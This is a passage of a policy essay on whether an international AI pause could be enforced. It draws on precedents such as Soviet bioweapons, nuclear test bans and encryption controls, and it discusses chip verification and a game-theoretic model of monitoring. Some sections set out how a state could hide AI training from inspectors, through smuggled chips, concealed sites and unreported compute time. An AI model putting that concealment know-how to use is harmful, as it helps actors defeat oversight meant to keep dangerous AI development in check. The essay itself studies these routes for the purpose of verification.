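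Another reply is that the objection applies only to badly designed pauses. A pause has failed if an exemption or secret cheating lets frontier work continue, and nobody is proposing that. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks pausing inevitably leads to militarisation, but it does not help governments choose between the agreements they can realistically get. A pause that is likely to acquire an exemption may be worse than none, and supporters need to say at what point they would reject such a pause.

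Bostrom accepts that a stricter agreement might avoid some of these dangers. If states banned all development of new frontier systems and could verify compliance, the work could not move into a protected military programme. This would also reduce the danger that leaders use such a programme to seize power at home. A signature alone would not be enough. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

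He thinks this stricter version could make a temporary halt permanent, because a tightly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for AI development to continue. He also thinks the authorities enforcing it might gain enough power to move the world towards totalitarian rule. A ban without exemptions would need more intrusive enforcement, because otherwise some states may continue in secret.

A time limit could reduce the danger of an agreement becoming permanent. Finke recommends that one run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. But if companies expected the agreement to lapse, they could spend the last months preparing to restart. A government could do the same, and might have more money and fewer duties to disclose its work.

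The timing of a pause also affects how likely governments are to evade it. Bostrom would generally wait until the dangerous system is within reach, since researchers could then learn most from studying it. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, partly because training is easier to restrict than use. They also thought that large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but could appear as governments recognised how superintelligence would affect their power. If they are right, a pause delayed until the danger is obvious would come after some of the secret programmes it was meant to prevent had already started.

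## What happened when earlier technologies were restricted?

Governments have sometimes banned work on dangerous technologies and sometimes reserved the best version for approved users. These cases partly test the objection that a pause would drive AI work into secret state programmes. The questions for each case are what the rule restricted, whom it exempted, whether the work stopped, moved or continued in secret, and how long outsiders took to find out.

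### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but set up no body to inspect for violations. It allowed work on dangerous germs for protective and peaceful purposes. A vaccine plant uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant, so a country breaking the ban could plausibly claim that its work was permitted.

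The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and expanded its weapons programme at about the same time. According to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, it built a network of biotechnology institutes alongside its existing military sites. Civilian authorities formally ran the institutes, and some of the research there was civilian, which helped hide the weapons work.

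Biopreparat, officially a pharmaceutical agency, was the centre of this network. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. He lists the defence, health and agriculture ministries, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB among the participating institutions. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians, while the highest estimates for the whole Soviet programme reach 65,000 people.

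The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected a weapons plant had no right to inspect it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his account showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992, the year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme.

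Western governments therefore took more than 17 years after the signing to learn the programme's true size, and they learned it from a defector.

The Soviet programme predated the convention. Chas (2022) dates it from 1928 or earlier to September 1992, compared with 1942 to 1969 for the American one. Because an existing military programme took on a civilian disguise, the case is much better evidence for Bostrom's worry that a state will sign an agreement and cheat than for his worry that a ban on companies will push civilian work into the military.

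The convention now has 189 parties, and Finke notes that none has used its withdrawal clause. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States. The convention has no inspectorate, so the parties have no agreed way to settle these disputes.

### Nuclear tests move underground

In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo forced the evacuation of Marshall Islanders and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation poisoning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the disaster with strengthening the movement against nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty, and the halt lasted until September 1961. The Soviet Union then carried out 58 atmospheric tests before the end of the year.

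The three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Yearly counts for the three, added up from Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, show what changed:

| Year | Atmospheric tests (including a few under water) | Underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 101 | 15 |
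| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 |

The United States had started moving its tests underground before the treaty, and 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 were underground. The Soviet Union moved later, from one underground test in 1962 to nine in 1964 and eighteen in 1966. From 1964 until testing ended in the early 1990s, the three countries exploded almost 1,200 more devices, all underground. Most nuclear tests served to develop weapons or study their effects, according to *The Nuclear Testing Tally* from the Arms Control Association, so the treaty did little to stop the work that mattered to the armed forces.

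The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did a good deal to protect the public from fallout by moving its members' tests underground. A fully contained underground test produces negligible fallout compared with an atmospheric one, according to the United Nations, although many underground tests leaked. France and China did not join the treaty and carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them. The last atmospheric test by any country was China's, on 16 October 1980, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

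The three parties kept the treaty partly because they could detect the tests it banned. An atmospheric explosion scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two superpowers could not agree on inspections to settle doubtful cases, so the treaty allowed underground tests. An AI treaty could similarly ban the largest training runs but leave states free to work on methods that need less computing power.

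A full nuclear test ban followed in 1996, but it is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, the Arms Control Association thinks the treaty created a strong norm against testing, and by its count only North Korea has tested since 1998.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property. The controversial ones make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, so scientists can study how a pandemic might start. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, 39 researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. But the pause lasted a year (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

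In October 2014, after safety lapses at its leading laboratories, the US government paused federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. The pause covered every federal agency, so scientists could not get a blocked project funded by another.

The head of a funding agency could exempt an experiment from the funding pause if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein points out that the word "urgently" ruled out necessary work that could wait. *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the notice from the National Institutes of Health, also excluded most testing of naturally occurring viruses from the pause.

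The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) counts 18 projects affected by the moratorium, of which seven received exemptions. Francis Collins, NIH's director at the time, put the figures at 21 projects and ten exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. On either count, between a third and half of the projects were able to continue.

At least two of the others spent their grants on different work during the pause, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, an official list from the US health department. Officials approved both projects in 2018, with changes to reduce the risks. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret studies, told CIDRAP, the news service of a University of Minnesota research centre, that his team would now propose experiments it could not do during the pause (CIDRAP's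 *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The pause had delayed these experiments but had not ended interest in them. It did not apply to foreign or privately funded laboratories, so the federal figures cannot show whether similar work moved there.

In December 2017 the health department replaced its 2014 pause with a review. A committee above the funding agency would use eight criteria to examine each proposal likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The White House guidance behind the review also covered classified research, which an earlier policy on risky biology had left out. No other department set up its own review, so in theory the pause continued for the rest.

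The committee reviewed only four proposals in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein writes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

A similar dispute concerns a project NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided the pause did not apply, but required the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Critics later argued that the pause should have covered the project. Any rule that restricts experiments based on their likely results depends on someone's prediction, and regulators of AI training face the same difficulty.

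A second halt began in 2025, and this time NIH said it would accept no requests for exceptions. The United States Government (2026) then issued a permanent policy, dated 20 July, which describes some research as too risky to do "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and refers possible cases to an independent body (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). It was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

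The first pause let a large share of the work continue through exemptions. The second, stricter pause stopped research that many scientists consider fairly safe. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September 2026 that forty projects suspended in 2025 would remain suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Extending the rules to privately funded research would need an act of Congress.

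### A weaker version for the public

Two American policies of the 1990s resemble access tiers more than bans. One concerned the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military runs. From 1990 the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so an ordinary receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Approved military receivers had secret keys that removed the errors.

The deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal were public knowledge, and people soon found ways around them. A ground station that knows its exact position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard set up such a service for ships, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another had introduced. During the Gulf War the military turned the errors off for a time, because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops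 were using civilian ones.

President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal on 1 May 2000, and typical civilian errors fell to between 10 and 20 metres. By then the military could jam the civilian signal in a war zone instead of degrading it everywhere. It also kept its separate encrypted signal, so access remained tiered.

The other policy restricted exports of encryption. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. The versions that companies could easily sell abroad generally had 40-bit keys, while the domestic version of a web browser might have 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher cracked one in eight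 days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

US export controls failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, published the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, exported it legally and had volunteers in Europe scan it back into a computer. Foreign companies could also write their own encryption software, because the mathematics was public.

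American companies complained that they were losing sales for no gain in security. Online shopping also created large civilian demand for strong encryption. Opponents argued in court that source code was protected speech, much as Legion Legaltech argued about Fable in 2026. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most consumer products with keys of any length, after a technical review.

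In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak encryption keys made for export, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The people at risk included Americans, whom the policy was supposed to protect.

Encryption also provides an example of a state secretly holding a technical lead. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered how two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The agency kept the discovery to itself, but its lead lasted only a few years, until American academics published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier work until 1997, two decades later. It seems to have made little practical use of the discovery, so this secret probably did less harm than a secret cyber weapon would have.

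### Licences for dangerous germs

The Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses users of dangerous pathogens in the United States, grew out of two incidents. In 1995 an American with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier, and Congress responded with controls on transfers between laboratories. In 2001 anthrax spores posted to journalists and senators killed five people. Congress then extended the controls to possession and required security checks on staff.

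Research continued under these rules, mostly in the open. However, vetting outsiders does not stop an attacker who already has legitimate access. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a later review by the National Academies found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

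Official laboratories also make mistakes. Epstein reports that in 2014 American government laboratories shipped live anthrax that should have been inactivated, contaminated a mild flu strain with deadly H5N1, and found vials of smallpox that should have been gone 35 years earlier. A register will miss materials that everyone has forgotten. Licensing makes careless or criminal use less likely, but the state has to apply it to its own staff as seriously as to everyone else.

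### Chemical weapons under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has done much better than the Biological Weapons Convention. It has 193 members and a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watched. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, because the ingredients of some weapons have civilian uses.

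Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, more than a decade after the extended deadline. Safe disposal and local opposition to incinerators caused most of the delay. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared stock of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

But countries may not declare all their chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared weapons. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force went on to use sarin and chlorine in several attacks. In 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had announced the year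 before that it had destroyed its whole declared stockpile.

In both cases the evidence came mainly from victims. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A few countries, including North Korea and Egypt, have never joined.

### Which features seem to matter

The table gives a rough judgment of each case. The gain-of-function entry refers to the pause of 2014.

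| Restriction | Could outsiders check it? | How useful was the forbidden thing to armies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No right to inspect | Uncertain, but Soviet leaders valued it | A large secret programme |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes, from a distance | High, but underground tests were a substitute | Full compliance by the first three parties |
| Gain-of-function research | Partly, through grant records | Low, as far as is known | A partial and temporary stop |
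| Accurate civilian GPS | Not needed, since the military controlled the signal | High | Workarounds, then wider access |
| Strong encryption | Poorly, since software is easy to copy | High | Spread abroad, then looser rules |
| Dangerous pathogens | Yes, through registration and inspection | Moderate | Research under licence, with accidents |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, for declared sites | Low for states with better weapons | Declared stocks destroyed, with some cheating |

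The table covers only seven cases, all famous because something notable happened. It could not include a secret programme that nobody ever discovered. The outcomes are also hard to attribute to particular causes, because states that join a treaty with inspectors may have been willing to give up the weapon anyway. The United States, for example, had decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons before the convention existed.

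How easily violations can be hidden seems to affect compliance more than how broad the ban is. The Soviet Union obeyed a narrow ban on nuclear tests, which its rivals could detect, but broke a broad ban on biological weapons by developing them in laboratories those rivals could not enter. Inspections helped with chemical weapons, but mostly in states that had declared their weapons.

States are more tempted to cheat on restrictions when a technology has military value, unless they have a legal substitute. The nuclear powers could accept the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty because it still let them develop warheads through underground testing. An exemption like this can win signatures but also defeat the agreement's purpose, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the agreement is for. The 1963 treaty reduced fallout, which was a real benefit even though the arms race continued. An AI treaty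 meant to prevent dangerous capabilities would achieve little if states could develop them by another route.

Countries can also break or get around numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships and their guns, and Finke finds it relevant to AI because it limited ships that nobody had built yet. Several parties violated its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice to leave. Better algorithms could similarly weaken a ceiling on computing power by letting developers build more capable models without exceeding it.

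### How AI differs

AI is worth far more to civilians than nerve gas or weaponised plague, which companies had little reason to lobby for. The US relaxed its encryption rules under commercial pressure, and an AI pause would cost companies far more than those rules did. Encryption is therefore a discouraging precedent for a long pause or a permanent gate, but less so for a short gate, which may need to last only a few months.

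AI also differs from earlier restricted technologies in how fast it changes. Finke contrasts the slow, roughly steady loss of ozone, which gave governments time to study the problem before setting limits, with the rapid and accelerating progress of AI. The West took 17 years to learn from a defector how large Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons programme, was. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, a secret AI programme could carry out its plans long before a defector exposed it.

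The destruction of a trained model is harder to verify than the destruction of a tonne of sarin, because inspectors can watch the sarin burn but can't confirm that no copies of the model remain. The chips used for training are probably easier to find than a fermenter in a vaccine plant, though much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

Finally, the Soviet programme employed thousands of people, and two of them eventually revealed it. An AI programme may need far fewer people, especially if models take over part of the research, which would leave fewer who might defect.

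## Could a state hide a frontier AI programme during a pause?

A state could disguise AI training during a pause, much as the Soviet Union disguised Biopreparat, because a data centre that trains models looks like one that runs them. But frontier training needs equipment on an industrial scale.

### What the state would have to conceal

A covert programme needs chips, a building, electricity and researchers. If it succeeds, it also has results that the state will want to use.

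| What the state must hide | How others might find it | How the state might conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records from the few companies that make them, or chips that report their own location | Buy through front companies, or set chips aside before the agreement begins |
| Building | Satellite images, permits and construction contracts | Use a tunnel, an old factory or a military base |
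| Electricity and cooling | New power lines, waste heat and utility records | Build beside a power station, or split the chips among several sites |
| Staff | Researchers who vanish from public work, interviews and defectors | Recruit early, and have AI models do part of the research |
| Results | Sudden progress in hacking or weapons, or stolen documents | Hold the model back until it is needed |

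In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. At the same 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a hidden site with the computing power of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need 750 megawatts. Energy efficiency has been improving by about a third each year, so a site built with 2029 chips might need only about 230 megawatts. Large aluminium smelters use more than that, so the site's electricity use alone might not attract attention.

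Satellites are most useful against big sites in open country, where analysts can follow construction over months and estimate power use from the cooling equipment. They are less useful against converted factories or underground sites. Barnett suggests combining satellite images with studies of the power grid and records of chip sales.

Researchers may be harder to hide than buildings. Barnett thinks few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them, at least until AI systems can do the research.

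### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two jobs. One is to check that the large-scale computing a state has declared obeys the rules. The other is to establish that the state has no large-scale computing it hasn't declared. In practice, inspectors would have four questions to answer:

- Did the declared computers do what the state reported? Inspectors compare its account with records of the models and their outputs.
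- Did that work obey the rules? They test the models and examine the data and code.
- Did a declared site also do unreported work? They account for all of its computing time.
- Does the state have a site that it never declared? They have to look for other data centres.

A state could cheat without a secret building if inspectors counted its chips but not its computing time. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100 chips, and its records account for only 24 days of work in a 30-day month. If the chips spent the other six days training a model at 40% of their top speed, they performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the ceiling in the treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

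*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, so that a state that defeats one layer still has to defeat the others. The layers include security features on the chips, taps on the network cables, analogue sensors, and measures that rely on people at the site.

Computing power suits this kind of inspection because frontier developers cannot do without it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two approaches: controlling where the hardware goes and redesigning it to help with enforcement.

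Under MIRI's draft, as Barnett summarises it, states would move their existing chips to declared sites, then track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. Equipment at the sites would check for banned training and for tampering. Barnett thinks new chips would be much easier to track than those already sold, because very few factories make them.

If states did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could give inspectors a full view of the work on each chip. As a last resort, they could cut power to the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Nobody could then use those chips to run existing models either, so a pause would cost far more.

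*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) discusses two problems with these checks, the trade-off between transparency and security and the difficulty of proving a negative. If inspectors find no secret data centre, it is less likely that one exists, but they can't rule it out. Harack also expects severe political resistance to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A pause on large training runs would be easier to verify than a limit on how armies use the models they already have.

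### Plan A's hidden project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what the group thinks the United States and China should do. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, halt AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a plan that draws on some of his writing. To prevent cheating, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records. They would then move almost all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare.

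He reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare. They say the verification hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. They also report that the plan's authors give anything like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

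The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip), before allowing for the chance of later detection.

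In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project is smaller and sits under a hydroelectric dam, which can supply power without new lines across open country. One author told a reader that the project had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and that the world total at the start of 2029 was about 200 million, roughly half of it used for AI research.

The hidden project would therefore have one four-hundredth of the world's AI computing power, or one two-hundredth of the part used for research. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the project would need 200 years to match one year of the world's work. But extra chips usually bring diminishing returns. The last column of this table assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power:

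| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's 200 million | Compared with the 100 million used for research | Years to match one year of the world's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the scenario's secret project) | 0.25% | 1 to 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 million (the supplement's median) | 0.75% | 1 to 67 | 8 |
| 3 million (all of the untraced 1.5%) | 1.5% | 1 to 33 | 6 |

Alexander reports that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under the square-root assumption, only the smallest of the three projects would take that long, at least if the open race would have needed about a year to produce such an advantage.

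The ratio may also understate the secret project's strength, because the world's research chips are split among many competing companies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can bring together enough computing power for one leading laboratory. If the largest company had a tenth of the world's research chips, the secret project would have a twentieth of that company's computing power and would need four or five years to match one year of the company's work.

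The ratio is also less reassuring if the declared programmes stop. Under Plan A, they keep advancing until 2035, so a small secret project falls further behind. In a complete halt, the project would only have to overtake a fixed frontier. Running at 40% of their top speed, 500,000 H100 chips would pass the compute ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about 83 minutes. A hidden stock that hardly matters under Plan A could therefore be dangerous under a stricter treaty, although the state would struggle to replace chips as they wore out.

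A reader of the scenario asked why a secret project would take ten years to do what the open race would do in about one, especially since the plan makes research public. The author replied that the secret project would have far fewer chips. New algorithms can leak to a secret project but chips cannot, so the plan slows work on algorithms and lets the declared stock of chips grow.

The extra chips make that choice risky. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, calls them "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. The plan would put each side's newest computers on territory the other side can reach, so that a government that broke the deal would risk losing them.

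The authors think other countries would probably detect a project of this size, and that by 2040 better lie detectors and AI auditing tools would make those countries very confident that none existed. Neither technology is ready for this use yet. The authors are more worried about covert projects if the deal begins after AI can already automate coding, since a small team could then get much more research out of the same chips.

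### Chips that are already missing

Plan A assumes that customer records can lead inspectors to almost every chip. Smuggling makes those records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% interval) to China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these chips, and the rest is Epoch's allowance for undetected smuggling.

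The median is larger than the secret project in Plan A. But the smugglers were evading American officials, and the chips probably went to many buyers. Beijing would have to collect them without leaving new evidence. By 2029 the chips would also be old and less efficient, so a secret site using them would need more electricity.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found restricted chips bundled into larger contracts and sold through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The group also traced 50 shipments that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only about $13.4 million, enough to buy hundreds of top chips at typical prices. These cases show how a state could get chips quietly, but not that it could get half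 a million chips this way.

### How long could an agreement hold?

Catching a cheat helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models mathematically how that time changes during a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower about six months behind agree to stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and the follower may secretly start again.

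Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With *F* for the leader's capability and *B* for the follower's, the follower improves at this rate:

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × e^(γ*t*) × φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ × max(*F* − *B*, 0)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, and the part after it is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader's ideas. The other symbols are:

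- *t* is the number of months since the start.
- *a* is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, for a country at capability 0.
- e^(γ*t*) is the growth in research capacity as the country adds chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much of it doubles research speed, so this factor doubles every year.
- φ(*B*)/φ(0) is the help that researchers get from better AI. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
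- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in the example. The max term becomes zero once the follower draws level, because it has nothing left to learn from the leader.

At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion of the leader's advances. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows, and must rely more on its own slower research. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch up, although it began only six months behind.

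If both countries obey a pause, the gap between them stays the same while both keep adding chips. After two years, the follower's research capacity has quadrupled, so if it started cheating then, it would catch up in 5.74 months.

Gan uses the term "response window" for the period in which discovering secret work is still useful. The window opens when the secret work starts. If the leader can restart at once, the window closes when the follower catches up. Each country has to decide whether the monitoring needed to catch a cheat within that window is worth paying for.

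Gan works out how likely detection must be to deter cheating by giving each outcome a value. In the example, a country gets 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If it is caught cheating in time, both race. Compared with complying, the country therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time must be at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

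Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring to give the same chance.

But each country gains only 1.5 from an agreement compared with a race, and monitoring lowers its payoff by 27 × *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement can therefore survive only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

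| Month of the pause | Months for a secret programme to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but the burden of doing so would outweigh the agreement's value to them.

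If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could tolerate a window as short as 3.45 months, and the agreement could hold until month 31.8 of a planned 36 instead of month 18.9. If it cost twice as much, they would need a window of 13.79 months, which is longer than they have even at the start. With the cost unchanged, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its own programme.

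Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and says that no evidence guides some of them, so these dates are not forecasts. Several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project's own scenario work. Small changes to the assumptions greatly change the results. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost. If both countries instead verified that they were doing the same safety research, an agreement could last until month 25.5, because complying would be worth more to each of them.

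The example also sets a low standard for deterrence. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a state that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader. In the same example, the leader could wait the full 36 months, restart, and still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

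In Gan's model, the follower cheats by secretly restarting its whole national programme and benefits from every chip the country has added, whereas China's secret project in Plan A has a small hidden stock of chips. Inspectors in a rival's declared data centres should find the larger operation easier to notice, so the model fits a loosely monitored pause better than one with Plan A's audits.

Gan's model also gives states a reason to limit the number of chips during a pause. If research capacity stopped growing, γ would be zero and the window would no longer shrink as the pause went on. Plan A instead lets the declared stock of chips grow. That makes a small hidden project less important, but a government that took back its declared data centres would have more chips to use. Since Plan A's halt lasts five years, the plan needs very reliable audits or some other way to slow the shrinking of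 the window.

### Is the chance to restrain AI shrinking?

Gan measures time from the start of a pause. Barnett's *The Closing Window* covers the years before one, and argues that governments are losing the ability to impose a pause at all. Chips are spreading to more countries, developers need less computing power for the same capability, and companies are trying to automate AI research. Some of these changes would be difficult to reverse, and Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to undo.

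Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold annual reduction in the computation needed for a given capability. Suppose a treaty left groups of 16 H100 chips unmonitored. One such group, running at 40% of its top speed, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft. After two years of algorithmic progress, it could train an equally capable model in about 200 days at the threefold annual rate, or about 12 hours at the sixtyfold rate.

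The estimates are too far apart to set a schedule for lowering the ceiling, but a fixed ceiling would soon fail at either rate. Barnett therefore thinks a halt of more than a few months would need some limits on research. The wide range also affects Plan A's estimate of a secret project, because that estimate assumes algorithms improve slowly.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how to prevent such improvements. One wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing new algorithms, and to place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. Publishing research would remove that advantage but give everyone else the algorithm. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if governments had the will to impose them, but worried that they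 would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Distributed training, in which computers at separate sites train one model together, is another way around chip limits. A hundred of the 16-chip groups could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would lose some, though large companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. Barnett lists possible responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A capable state might disguise its traffic to avoid detection by the providers.

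Stockpiles are a more immediate problem, because the prospect of a treaty gives governments a reason to hide chips before it takes effect. Barnett recommends that governments find existing stocks now, require new chips to report their location in order to work, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips. He also wants to keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places.

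Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. One weakness of that reasoning is that it would support immediate action at almost any date, whatever the evidence. Waiting would also help inspectors in one respect, because much of the monitoring equipment still needs development. But the smuggling figures support Barnett's case for acting early on chips, and governments could start tracking chips without agreeing to a pause. The case for early limits on research is weaker, because they would impose larger burdens while governments were still deciding whether they wanted a halt.

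Ordinary military secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to remove. A state might refuse to open a data centre because it breaks codes or designs weapons there, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it was hiding AI training instead. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept the equivalent for AI.

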